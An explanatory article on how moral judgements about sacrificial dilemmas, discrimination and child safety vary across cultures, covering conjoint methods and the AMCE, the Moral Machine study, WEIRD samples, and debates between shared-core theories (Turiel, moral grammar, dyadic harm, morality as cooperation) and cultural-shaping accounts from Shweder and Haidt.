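# Cultural variation in moral judgements about sacrifice, discrimination and child safety

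## What is compared when moral judgements are compared across cultures

Psychologists, anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers study how far people in different societies agree about right and wrong, often by describing a situation to people in several countries and recording their verdicts. The verdicts are partly alike and partly different, and researchers disagree about why. Some think everyone judges by the same basic principles but weighs them differently or holds different beliefs about the facts. Others think culture forms the principles themselves. This disagreement arises in cases about killing one person to save several, about whose life or interests come first, and about the risks a child may run.

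The best-known case of the first kind involves a runaway trolley. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) put one version to volunteers online in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. An empty boxcar rolls out of control towards five people on a railway track. A man can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. If he does nothing, the five die. Philosophers call this a sacrificial dilemma, an imagined case in which killing or harming one person would save several others. Two societies can differ in how many of their members would have the man flip the switch. They can also differ over which details matter, for instance whether it is worse to push someone into the boxcar's path than to divert it.

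In the second case, the brakes of a self-driving car fail, and the car will kill either a child or an old person. People in two societies might both favour the child, but one much more strongly than the other. People in a third might think that the old should come first, or that age gives nobody a better claim to live. This case involves discrimination in the broad sense of treating people differently because of a personal feature or group membership, such as age, sex, status, religion or nationality.

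In the third case, a seven-year-old wants to walk to school alone, and the parents have to decide whether to allow it. Depending on where they live, neighbours may see this as a normal step in growing up or as neglect. Their judgements can depend on what they think parents owe a child, but also on traffic, crime and whether other adults along the way keep an eye on children, so two people who agree completely about a parent's duties could still disagree about the walk.

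### Judgements, norms, cultures and countries

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act is right, wrong, permissible or required, not a prediction of what that person would do. For example, someone may judge that the man in a trolley dilemma ought to flip the switch, but admit that they could not do it themselves.

Moral judgements can be hard to tell apart from other judgements. A person who disapproves of the seven-year-old's walk may think it immoral, illegal or merely unwise. Subject matter doesn't settle the question either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* gives the example of someone raised to believe that it is morally wrong for adult men to wear shorts. Many psychologists use a distinction, emphasised by Elliot Turiel, between acts that seem wrong only because a convention or an authority forbids them and acts that seem wrong regardless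 of any rule, which people explain by pointing to harm, rights or justice. A researcher who asks only whether an act is "wrong" leaves each respondent to decide which kind of wrongness is meant.

A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow, expect of one another and enforce by approval or blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists correction, disapproving body language, gossip, ostracism and even violence as forms of enforcement. Norms also govern matters that few people would call moral, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. A person's own judgement can differ from the group's norm. For example, a mother may think it acceptable for her child to walk to school but still drive the child there because she knows the neighbours would disapprove of the walk.

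Culture is the stock of values, beliefs, norms, skills and traditions that people in a population share and learn from one another. Researchers have no agreed definition, and Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, note that two anthropologists had counted 164 by 1952. Most definitions describe culture as fairly stable and shared by a population. Social learning is also essential because it distinguishes culture from genetic inheritance and from direct reactions to surroundings. If parents in one town keep children indoors because the road outside is dangerous, and would stop if the road closed, the difference between that town and the next need not be cultural.

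Most comparative studies report results by country because country is easy to record. A website, for example, can infer it from a visitor's internet address. Country works as a stand-in for culture only if people within a country resemble one another and differ from people elsewhere. Some of this is to be expected, because schools, courts and broadcasters tend to be national, and travel was slow and expensive for most of history. But colonial governments often drew borders with little regard for who lived on either side. Britain created modern Nigeria in 1914 by merging two neighbouring colonies for administrative convenience. In some regions, people on both sides of a border share nearly the same culture, while quite different cultures exist within the same country.

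Taras and colleagues also pooled 558 studies that used the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's popular framework for cultural values, and found that about 80 per cent of the variation lay within countries rather than between them. Hofstede designed the framework around values at work, so the share could well be different for moral judgements about sacrifice or child safety. Still, the finding is a good reason not to use a national average to describe individuals, or to assume that everyone in a country has the same moral outlook. Cultures also contain dissenters, borrow from their neighbours and change over time.

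### What people judge and what is right

Surveys can answer the descriptive question of what people judge to be right, but they do not settle the normative question of what is right. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving issued a rule against distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age. If a survey then showed that most Germans would have the car spare the child, the commission could accept that finding and keep its rule, because the rule was meant to guide how cars should act, not to predict public opinion.

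The two questions are easy to confuse because "morality" can mean either the code that a society or person actually endorses or the code that all rational people would endorse under suitable conditions. "Relativism" is also ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) distinguishes two claims. The empirical claim is that moral disagreements between societies are deep, widespread and more significant than the agreements. The other is that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to a group's traditions, convictions or practices. A further view, itself a moral position, is that people ought to tolerate those with whom they disagree. Philosophers generally accept that the empirical claim does not directly establish the claim about truth, since people might be able to resolve even a deep disagreement by reasoning. Worldwide agreement would not prove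 a judgement correct either, because everyone could share a mistake.

Comparative studies therefore provide direct evidence only about the empirical claim. They still have some philosophical relevance, because most arguments for relativism about moral truth start from the extent of disagreement and would be much weaker if that disagreement turned out to be shallow.

### How researchers ask

One common tool is the vignette, a short description of a situation. Respondents rate the act it describes on a scale, say from 1 for "completely wrong" to 7 for "completely acceptable". A respondent can rate both acts in a pair as acceptable, or neither, and can also rate one as slightly worse than the other.

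In a forced choice, the respondent has to pick one of two options. This suits situations in which somebody must lose, and it reveals priorities that polite answers on a rating scale might hide. But it records a preference even when the respondent has none. Someone who thinks a car should never choose by age must still pick the child or the old person, and the data don't distinguish that answer from a real preference.

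A nationally representative survey is a way of selecting people, so researchers can combine it with either kind of question. They choose a sample that matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and education, which lets them generalise from a few thousand answers to a whole country. This is expensive, and Awad, Dsouza and colleagues judged it close to impossible for a design with many features and hundreds of countries and territories (*The Moral Machine experiment*, 2018). They relied instead on volunteers who visited the Moral Machine website to choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare.

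In ethnography, an anthropologist lives in a community for months or years, watches what people do, and asks them about it in their own language and on their own terms. A few philosophers have done such fieldwork, including Richard Brandt and John Ladd, who studied the moral values of Native Americans in the 1950s. Fieldwork may well be the best way to study judgements about the walk to school, because an observer can see who scolds the parents, who watches the road, and whether anyone thinks there is anything to discuss. But field reports are hard to convert into numbers that can be compared across countries. Observers also bring preconceptions, and even an unbiased observer may struggle to distinguish what people value from what they like to believe about themselves.

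### The conjoint experiment and the AMCE

If researchers ask whether a car should spare a young girl or an old man, and most people choose the girl, the answer might reflect her age, her sex, or a guess that she is healthier. Age, sex and assumed health vary together in this question, so asking it of more people would not show which of them influenced the choice.

A conjoint experiment separates the effects of features that usually occur together. Researchers describe each option by a list of features and set the features at random, so that over many choices each feature appears in many combinations with the others. Market researchers took up the method in the early 1970s to study what consumers want. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) explains what the method can establish about causes. In one of its examples, Americans acted as immigration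 officials. Each saw five pairs of imaginary applicants who differed in sex, education, profession, language skills, country of origin and other respects. The respondents chose which of each pair to admit, then rated both from 1 to 7. With this design, researchers can estimate how much country of origin counts by itself. A direct question about a "Mexican" or "German" immigrant cannot reveal this, because respondents make their own assumptions about the immigrant's other features.

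The quantity that Hainmueller and colleagues proposed for summarising the answers is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It remains one of the most common targets of conjoint research, according to *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026). Applied to age in the self-driving car, the idea runs as follows. Take one scenario and fix everything except the age of one character. Find the probability that respondents spare the character when young, find the probability when the same character is old, and subtract. Do this again for every other combination of features, and average the differences, weighting each combination by how often it occurs. Nobody can observe the same respondent making the same choice for the first time under both conditions. Because chance assigned the features, however, a comparison of averages across many respondents gives the same answer. In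 short:

AMCE of youth = P(young character spared) − P(old character spared)

For the Moral Machine, Awad and colleagues put this figure at 0.49. It does not mean that 49 per cent of people favour the young. In the dilemmas about age one side was young and the other old, and respondents had to spare exactly one side, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Write p for the probability of sparing the young. Then

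p − (1 − p) = 0.49, so 2p = 1.49 and p = 0.745.

Respondents spared the young about 74.5 per cent of the time and the old about 25.5 per cent. An average marginal component effect (AMCE) of 0 would have meant an even split, and an AMCE of 1 would have meant that respondents always spared the young. Survey researchers call the 74.5 per cent figure a marginal mean. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on AI regulation, defines a marginal mean as the average probability that people choose an option with a given feature.

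The conversion depends on the design. If the researchers had instead chosen the age of each side separately, with equal chances of young and old, half the pairs would have matched young with young or old with old, and respondents could not have used age to choose between them. The same respondents would then have spared a young side in 62.25 per cent of its appearances and an old side in 37.75 per cent, and the AMCE would have dropped to 0.245 with no change in anyone's morals. The mix of other features also matters. If people favour the young less when the young are crossing against a red light, an experiment with more jaywalkers will produce a smaller AMCE for age. Comparisons between countries avoid this problem only when respondents everywhere face the same mix.

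An AMCE is also an average over people, so very different societies can have the same AMCE. A figure of 0.49 could come from a population in which about three quarters of people always spare the young and the rest always spare the old, or from one in which everybody spares the young except in about a quarter of cases, when some other feature outweighs age.

### WEIRD samples and the turn to large comparisons

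For most of its history, experimental psychology could not have detected such differences between societies, because researchers rarely studied people outside a few of them. In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) called the usual subjects WEIRD, because they came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They cited an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, which found that 96 per cent of subjects came from Western industrialised countries, where about 12 per cent of the world's population lives. The United States alone supplied 68 per cent of subjects, and many of the Americans were undergraduates taking psychology courses.

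A narrow sample is not a problem if people everywhere respond alike, or if the sample happens to fall near the middle of the human range. Henrich and colleagues argued that researchers had mostly assumed one or the other without checking, and that in many areas WEIRD people were unusual. They still expected humans to share a great deal of psychology, but thought that nobody could reliably identify the shared part from such a narrow sample.

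Adding one or two more countries does little to explain why moral judgements agree or differ. Agreement between Americans and Canadians could come from a universal feature of the mind or from anything else the two populations share. Americans and Japanese differ in religion, wealth, family life and much else, any of which could explain a disagreement between them. With dozens of varied countries, researchers can begin to separate these explanations, which is the main scientific case for the very large studies that followed. Henrich co-authored one of them, the Moral Machine experiment. To reach that many countries, its organisers accepted anyone who visited the website, which they could offer in ten languages, so they could not guarantee that the respondents in each country resembled the rest of its population.

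## The view that all people share a moral core

The shared-core view holds that everyone judges by the same basic moral principles or mental processes. Oliver Scott Curry, an anthropologist at Oxford, wrote for ProSocial World (2018) that "there is a common core of universal moral principles". Comparing dozens of countries can test this view only if its defenders specify what should appear everywhere. Several groups of researchers who hold some version of it have tried, but they disagree about what belongs in the core. The candidates include a distinction that small children draw, a rule that nobody teaches, a way of perceiving harm, and a set of solutions to problems of cooperation.

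### Social domain theory

Elliot Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional wrongs is central to a theory of how children develop. In *The Development of Moral and Social Judgments*, Turiel and Banas (2020) argue that children form separate systems of thought for morality, social convention and personal matters. Conventions, such as school uniforms or forms of address, keep a group organised, while personal matters, such as whom to befriend, are up to the individual. On this view, children notice early on that hitting hurts, whatever adults think of it, rather than starting with one list of things adults forbid and sorting it out later.

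Interviewers test whether a child's judgement is moral or conventional by asking whether the act would be all right if there were no rule against it. MoralEdK12's *Social Domain Theory*, a resource for teachers, reproduces an interview with a four-year-old girl who had just seen a boy hit another child at preschool. She knew of a rule against hitting hard. When asked whether hitting hard would be all right without the rule, she said no, "Because he could get hurt and start to cry." When asked the same question about a breach of convention, such as calling a teacher by her first name, children usually answer that it would be fine if the school allowed it. Interviewers can also ask whether the act would be acceptable if the teacher permitted it, or in a country with different rules. They class a judgement as moral if the child holds to it throughout and explains it by harm, unfairness or rights.

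Researchers have reported this pattern in Korea, Nigeria and Hong Kong as well as the United States. To test whether children from strict religious communities treat every wrong as disobedience to God, Larry Nucci and Turiel interviewed Amish-Mennonite and Orthodox Jewish children, among others. They asked the children to imagine that God had made no rule about an act. Most thought that working on the day of worship would then be all right, but that hitting and stealing would still be wrong.

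Under the theory, conventions can differ without limit, and so can the range of matters that a society leaves to the individual. People may also balance the domains differently when they conflict. For example, whether a seven-year-old may walk to school involves the child's welfare, the parents' authority and the child's own wishes, and two societies that recognise all three could still decide differently. The theory is incompatible, however, with a society whose members think that unprovoked hitting becomes right once an authority permits it, or who do not distinguish morality from convention at all. The anthropologist Richard Shweder argued from research in India that many people there do not make this distinction.

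Much of the early evidence also concerned schoolyard harms between children, and adults may judge other kinds of harm differently. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, tested adults, mostly in small-scale societies. Their respondents tended to judge a wrong less severely if it had happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority had approved it. This is hard to reconcile with Turiel's view that moral judgements are distinguished by their independence from place and authority.

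A defender can reply that a less serious wrong is still a wrong. Someone may blame an eighteenth-century captain less than a modern one for flogging a sailor, and still think that both acted wrongly. This reply works if people only judge an act less wrong, but it fails for that act if many people in some society judge it not wrong at all. Turiel's test would then be a poor way to sort adult judgements, even if it works for John and the other child. Passing the test would not make a judgement correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* points out that researchers in this tradition sometimes offer evidence that a judgement is moral and then write as though they had shown that it is true.

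### Universal moral grammar

*Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) suggests that people judge right and wrong using principles they cannot state, much as native speakers of English can hear that a sentence is badly formed, often without knowing why. The philosopher John Rawls had earlier compared the sense of justice to the sense of grammaticality. The model of grammar came from the linguist Noam Chomsky. In it, children can learn any human language because they are born with the outline that all languages share.

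John Mikhail, a legal scholar, turned the comparison with linguistics into a research programme. The first step is to collect considered judgements and look for rules that would produce them all, much as a linguist looks for rules that produce the sentences speakers accept. Trolley cases are useful because they hold the number of deaths constant. One person dies and five live whether a man diverts a boxcar or stops it by pushing someone into its path. A rule that only counted deaths would treat both cases alike, yet many people accept the diversion and reject the push.

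Mikhail argues that people unconsciously work out the causal order of events and the agent's plan before they judge. The man who pushes can save the five only through the collision, whereas the man at the switch could save them even if the side track were empty. The doctrine of double effect, which forbids harming a person as a means but sometimes permits harm as a foreseen side effect, therefore separates the two cases. Parents do not normally teach this doctrine to their children, and Hauser and colleagues ask how a child could acquire a moral grammar when her experience is so limited compared with the judgements she makes. Chomsky argued that part of the structure of language is innate, and defenders of moral grammar say the same of morality.

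Grammar also offers a model of how cultures could differ. Verbs come before their objects in English and after them in Japanese, and on Chomsky's account a child only has to learn which order the local language uses. Hauser and colleagues raise the possibility that a universal moral grammar similarly lets each child build a particular moral grammar. They even ask whether people with different moral grammars might find one another as incomprehensible as speakers of Chinese and Italian do. To take an invented example, every society might forbid unjustified intentional killing but reach very different verdicts, because culture might determine which justifications count (self-defence, war, an insult to the family) and whose deaths the rule covers.

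*Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, a comparison of Russian and Western respondents, describes such variation as "predictable and constrained". Both groups judged harm to be worse when it was a means rather than a side effect, when it resulted from action rather than omission, and when it involved physical contact. Differences between countries in how many people would have the man flip the switch matter little to this theory. A stronger challenge would be a society whose members reliably preferred harm as a means to the same harm as a side effect, or saw no difference between the two.

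However, the distinction depends on what the agent intended, and people do not always care equally about intentions. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that the weight people give to intentions varies with the kind of judgement, the relationship between the parties, and culture. In some societies, for instance, people hold that nobody can know another person's mind. Kupfer and colleagues explain this variation in terms of costs and benefits, which does not seem to fit the idea of a fixed grammar well.

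Defenders of a moral grammar can answer that the weight given to intention is one of the settings that vary between cultures. That is possible, but the answer would be much more convincing if they listed the settings in advance, as linguists can say which word orders to look for before they visit a new community. If defenders add a setting each time somebody reports a new difference, no difference could count as evidence against their view.

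### Morality as perceived harm

A rule against harming people as a means does not define harm or specify who can suffer it. The psychologist Kurt Gray and colleagues think that most moral variation comes from different answers to those two questions. In *The theory of dyadic morality*, Chelsea Schein and Gray propose that people carry a rough mental template of a wrong, in which an intentional agent damages a vulnerable "patient", the one who suffers the harm. The more closely an act seems to fit the template, the more immoral it seems, and people perceive this fit intuitively rather than by reasoning. "Harm" here therefore means harm as the person judging sees it, even if a doctor could find none.

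*Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (Gray and Pratt, 2025) reviews work in philosophy, anthropology and psychology. Gray and Pratt argue that perceptions of harm everywhere draw on the same elements, including intention, causation and suffering, but that culture affects how people combine them. They therefore hold that many different values arise from a common moral mind.

Food taboos are a good test of this view because they seem to outsiders to have no victim. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* treats them as "higher-order harms". A small child easily understands why biting a sister is wrong, because she cries. To understand why eating pork is wrong, the child must first learn a worldview in which eating pork damages something that matters. This would explain why purity rules appear later in childhood than rules against hurting people, and why they differ more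 between societies.

Cultures might also differ over who is easily hurt. The closest evidence comes from politics. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, by Womick, Kubin and colleagues, reports twelve studies in which liberals and conservatives made different assumptions about who is especially vulnerable to mistreatment. The possible victims fell into four clusters: the environment, "the Othered", the powerful and the divine. These assumptions predicted people's moral judgements. Countries might plausibly differ in a similar way, for instance over how fragile a seven-year-old is, but studies of liberals and conservatives cannot establish that.

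Gray sums up his theory in a 2025 book, quoted by *Intelligence and Moral Development*, by saying that people who fight over morality are always fighting over "competing perceptions of harm". Ditto, Liu and Wojcik (2012) objected that an early version of the theory made condemnation and perceived harm almost the same thing. For example, if a man eats pork alone and a neighbour condemns him, a defender of the theory can suggest harm to the man's soul, to God or to the community, even if nobody is hurt. If such a victim can always be found, "perceived harm" fits any judgement and therefore cannot explain any. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* makes nearly the opposite objection, that the theory's agent and suffering patient amount to fixed conditions for a moral wrong, whereas people's categories shift with context.

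Defenders of Gray's theory answer the charge that it stretches the idea of harm by saying that researchers can measure perceived harm separately from wrongness. They can ask people whether an act has a victim, and make them answer too quickly to invent one. When Gray and colleagues did this in 2014, people under time pressure saw more victims in supposedly harmless wrongs, so the victims were probably not excuses invented afterwards. The theory would be hard to defend if some society strongly condemned an act in which its members saw no victim even on quick, indirect measures, or if people plainly saw deliberate damage to someone vulnerable and did not mind, with no justification to offer.

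So the theory can fail, but the reply does not settle whether perceived harm causes condemnation or the reverse. An article in The Psychologist describes the template as both detecting harm and filling it in where it seems absent. If condemning an act can make people see a victim, perceived harm and condemnation would be strongly correlated whichever caused the other. Experiments that change people's beliefs about harm and then measure their verdicts are more informative.

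### Morality as cooperation

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour that solve problems people face when they live together. These problems are non-zero-sum games, in which both sides can gain, or at least avoid a loss, if they act in the right way. For instance, two people who fight over a field may both be injured, but they can avoid the fight by following a rule that whoever held the field first keeps it. The researchers predict that people in every culture regard all seven kinds of behaviour as morally good, and they tested this prediction on written accounts of 60 societies. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer program to extend the search to 256 societies.

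| Problem | Conduct expected to count as good | Found in 60 societies, read by people (Curry and colleagues) | Estimated for 256 societies, read by machine (Alfano and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting relatives | Helping kin | 78% | 80% |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Helping one's group | 73% | 90% |
| Exchange that free riders could exploit | Returning favours and injuries | 72% | 74% |
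| Contests: showing strength | Bravery (by machine, also generosity) | 53% | 81% |
| Contests: giving way | Respecting superiors | 58% | 84% |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Fair division | 15% | 47% |
| Deciding who keeps a resource | Respecting property | 90% | 78% |

The 60 societies come from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies whose compilers chose them to represent the world's main regions. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived in each for more than a year. Curry and colleagues collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it presented any of the seven kinds of conduct as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The readers settled disagreements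 by discussion. They disagreed most about fairness, because the third reader included sharing in general and not only the division of something in dispute.

Curry and colleagues found that people considered cooperative conduct good in 961 of 962 observations. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft because it showed dominance. Seven other paragraphs about Chuuk described respect for property as good. Curry and colleagues concluded that David Hume was right to think that people everywhere esteem the same virtues, and that John Locke was wrong to claim in 1690 that there is hardly a moral principle that some society does not disregard.

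The result is impressive but not quite as strong as 961 out of 962 sounds, because the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough for a positive code. The low figure for fairness does not mean that 85 per cent of societies reject it. The ethnographers were not looking for these seven values, and societies with more pages in the archive tended to show more of them. The study's best-supported finding is that none of the societies treats any of the seven as generally bad.

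The machine-read extension adds less evidence than its size suggests. Alfano and colleagues compiled lists of words associated with each value and had a program count them in 9,653 paragraphs. They tested the program on paragraphs that people had already read. Readers had found family values in 138 of these, but the program flagged 579, and only 110 of those were correct. It also cannot distinguish a passage that praises helping one's family from one that condemns it. Alfano and colleagues argue that the program overestimates by about the same amount everywhere, so the new societies probably resemble the original 60. They suggest using language models in future work, but *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (2026) gives reason for caution about those too. In *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* (2025), AI models instead derived moral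 categories from lists of acts thought to bring divine punishment, without starting from a set of seven values.

The wider search found one ethnographer's report that the !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and that their heroes are healers. It also found descriptions of admiration for daring theft among Bedouin, Greek shepherds and Pashtuns. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between cooperative values, in which courage, for example, outweighs respect for property. The theory allows for this, because Curry and colleagues expect societies to rank the seven values differently according to the problems they face. They had the impression that family came before group in some societies and after it in others. They also expect people to condemn cooperative conduct when it defeats some larger cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another to rob a bank.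 A real counterexample would be a society that condemned one of the seven values when there was no such conflict. Critics may fairly ask how thoroughly researchers would have to look for a conflict before concluding that there was none.

Another way to refute the theory is to find a part of morality that has nothing to do with cooperation. In a comment published with the 2019 study, the psychologist Paul Bloom proposed the treatment of the dead, sexual morality and hitting. Bloom doubted that people outraged by a man who has sex with a pig are upset because he is a bad cooperator. Bloom also thinks any community on earth would condemn a stranger who walks up to someone and punches them in the face.

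Curry and colleagues reply that hitting is not wrong in itself, and that cooperation explains why people condemn an unprovoked punch but accept force in punishment or self-defence. They propose that infidelity and promiscuity threaten marriage, which they see as a cooperative arrangement, and that bestiality counts as shameful because it suggests a man cannot attract a mate. They attribute rules about disposing of corpses to the risk of infecting other people. The answer about hitting is the most convincing of the three. It also conflicts with the perceived-harm theory, since Curry and colleagues deny that harm is a basic moral category. Much of the answer about sex is speculation, as they partly concede when they call sexual morality poorly understood.

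Two other commentators, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, raised the trolley problem. Saving five people seems more cooperative than sparing one, yet many people think it wrong to kill the one. Curry and colleagues replied that morals are rules for particular conditions, not open-ended calculations of the best outcome. That is reasonable, but it leaves them without a prediction about which trolley cases people will accept.

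Curry and colleagues' theory bears more clearly on discrimination. The readers of the 3,460 paragraphs counted favouring one's family or group as moral conduct. If Curry and colleagues are right, a universal morality includes reasons to favour one's own people. An official who gives a job to a cousin over a better-qualified stranger may be following one universal value while violating another, and societies can differ over which should take priority.

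## The view that culture forms moral judgement

According to the cultural-shaping view, culture forms people's moral values rather than only ranking values that everyone already has. Children learn from the people around them what counts as harm, whom they must protect and which acts are wrong in themselves, and as adults they find these judgements obvious. Defenders of this view can accept that all humans are born with some capacity for sympathy, anger and disgust, but they think these capacities leave many moral questions unsettled.

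### A temple town and a university neighbourhood

The best-known evidence for this view comes from interviews in India and the United States. *Culture and moral development* (Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller, 1987) compared families in Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago, with families living around a medieval Hindu temple in Bhubaneswar, in eastern India. In *The Righteous Mind*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt puts the total at 600 interviews. In Chicago the team interviewed 180 children aged five to thirteen and 60 adults. In Bhubaneswar they interviewed a matching group of Brahmans, members of the priestly caste, and 120 people from "untouchable" castes.

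The interviewers used 39 very short stories in which someone breaks a rule of one of the two places. They asked whether the act was wrong and how serious it was. They also asked questions similar to Turiel's to find out whether people regarded the rule as moral or merely conventional.

People in both cities condemned a man who kicks a sleeping dog. The Americans thought it wrong for a husband to beat his wife because she had gone to the cinema alone again after he warned her not to, but the Indians generally did not. The Americans also objected when a son claimed most of his dead father's property and left little for his married sister, which the Indians accepted. The Indians condemned a widow who regularly eats fish and an eldest son who has a haircut and eats chicken the day after his father dies, while the Americans saw nothing wrong with either. Brahman children ranked the son's behaviour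 as the most serious of all 39 breaches.

Even five-year-olds in Bhubaneswar thought that most breaches of rules about food, clothing and relations between the sexes were wrong everywhere, and that nobody could make them right. Shweder and colleagues concluded that people there made almost no use of the idea of a mere convention, and they found little use of it in Chicago either. The Americans thought that widows anywhere should eat what they like, and that a country which banned them from eating fish was in the wrong. They did not regard the ban as a custom that suited India. Shweder therefore suspected that the distinction between morality and convention is itself a product of societies that put the individual first, where any rule that limits personal freedom without preventing harm will look like a convention.

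Shweder later proposed that people think about morality in three ways, which cultures develop to different degrees. In the ethics of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences, and acts are wrong because they harm someone, treat someone unjustly or violate a right. In the ethics of community, a person holds a position in a family, caste or nation, and wrongdoing means failing in duty, respect or obedience. In the ethics of divinity, a person is a spiritual being who should stay pure, so a degrading act can be wrong even if it hurts nobody. Someone might condemn the son's inheritance because his sister has an equal right to it, or defend it because the son has duties to the family that she does not.

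Shweder holds that children absorb all this more from everyday life than from explicit lessons, by noticing who eats first, whom they may not touch and who sleeps beside whom. He studied sleeping arrangements in 160 Bhubaneswar families and described them in Items & Issues (2000).

### The reply about unseen victims

Turiel, Killen and Helwig (1987) replied that many of the stories meant different things in the two cities. People in Bhubaneswar believed that a father's soul would not receive salvation if his son ate chicken soon after the death. They also considered fish a "hot" food that arouses sexual desire, so a widow who ate it might take a lover and offend her dead husband's spirit. Given these beliefs, both acts have a victim, and Turiel and colleagues concluded that the Indians shared the Americans' idea of morality but thought that more things caused harm. They also doubted Shweder's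 questions, because he had found few conventional judgements even among Americans, who make many of them in Turiel's own studies.

This explains the fish and the chicken well. It is less helpful with the beaten wife and the sister who inherits little, because the people who accepted those acts could see who was worse off. Turiel could argue that they also believed, for instance, that a household falls apart when a husband cannot enforce his authority, or that a married daughter can rely on her husband's family. People in Bhubaneswar may have held such beliefs, but that needs evidence. Even for the fish and the chicken, the interviews could not show whether the explanation is right, because Shweder and colleagues had not asked whether the acts hurt anyone.

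### Offensive acts without a victim

Haidt agreed with Turiel that this question was missing, though he suspected that Shweder was right. *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (Haidt, Koller and Dias, 1993) reports interviews with 360 people in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre in the prosperous south and Recife in the poorer north-east. In each city, they interviewed 30 adults and 30 children aged ten to twelve from each of two social classes, high and low. All or nearly all of the high-class adults were university students.

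The researchers wrote stories about private acts that would offend many people but seemed to hurt nobody. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with it. In others, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it, a son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week, and a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. One story, used only with adults, describes a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. The interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the respondent, whether anyone should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be all right for another country to have such a custom. If morality everywhere is about harm, people who see no victim should be willing to leave the person alone.

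The table gives the adults' answers as percentages, averaged over the five stories.

| Adults | Named someone who might be hurt | Would stop or punish the person | Thought the custom wrong in any country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low class | 40 | 63 | 70 |
| Recife, high class | 41 | 35 | 26 |
| Porto Alegre, low class | 51 | 57 | 64 |
| Porto Alegre, high class | 35 | 34 | 29 |
| Philadelphia, low class | 34 | 63 | 63 |
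| Philadelphia, high class | 28 | 19 | 14 |

The two groups in Recife named a victim about equally often, but the poorer adults were far more likely to think the custom wrong in any country. When Haidt and colleagues kept only the answers from people who had said that an act was harmless but would bother them, the large differences between the classes remained. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, whether an act bothered people predicted their verdict better than whether they saw harm in it. The reverse was true in the permissive groups.

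People's reasons also differed. The Philadelphia students appealed to harm, rights or freedom in 59 per cent of their explanations, while the poorer adults in Recife did so in 15 per cent. The Recife adults more often mentioned duty and respect, or restated the rule. Few people anywhere spoke of purity or sin, except about the chicken, so the study is only weak evidence for an ethics of divinity outside India.

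These results are a serious problem for Turiel's theory, but they also do not show a simple difference between countries. Among adults, class mattered much more than city. Poor Philadelphians answered more like poor Brazilians than like students at the nearby University of Pennsylvania, and Haidt concluded that moral views varied more within the two nations than between them. In Philadelphia all the richer respondents were white and all the poorer ones Black, but the class difference also appeared in Porto Alegre, where all respondents were white.

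Children's judgements also varied by city. The interviewers first taught the children that countries may have different customs, and almost all of them accepted this. Even so, 87 per cent of the poorer children in Recife thought that breaking a school's uniform rule was wrong in any country, almost as many as thought this about pushing a child off a swing. Only 17 per cent of the poorer children in Philadelphia thought that breaking the uniform rule was wrong everywhere.

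The cultural-shaping view is compatible with the class difference, because rich and poor people in the same city may live by separate norms. Pandya, Jensen and Bhangaokar (2023), in *Moral reasoning among children in India*, also found that richer children used the ethics of autonomy more than poorer children did. But classes also differ in schooling, security and exposure to crime, and neither study can show which of these matters.

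The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out two weaknesses in Haidt and colleagues' test. Turiel's school does not treat a wish to punish as a sign of a moral judgement, since people also punish breaches of convention. Haidt and colleagues also never asked whether an authority could make the acts acceptable. Two later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues used questions much closer to Turiel's, with acts such as defecating in a Buddhist temple. Respondents still gave the answers that Turiel considers typical of moral wrongs for many acts that they called harmless. These results answer the complaint about the questions, but they do not fully answer Gray, whose experiments under time pressure suggest that people may sense a victim whom they do not mention in an unhurried interview.

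Some differences between societies have little to do with unseen victims. In a study that Haidt and colleagues cite, Joan Miller, one of Shweder's co-authors, described people in need of help to respondents in India and the United States. Almost all the Indians thought that others had a moral obligation to help, while the Americans tended to see helping as a personal choice. Both groups could see that a person would suffer without help, so they apparently disagreed about whose responsibility it was.

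### Moral foundations theory

Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004 to explain both the shared and the variable parts of morality. They think evolution has prepared people everywhere to care about a small set of matters, on which each culture builds its own morality. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. This shared core is broader than Turiel's, and the theory still gives culture a large role in forming moral judgement.

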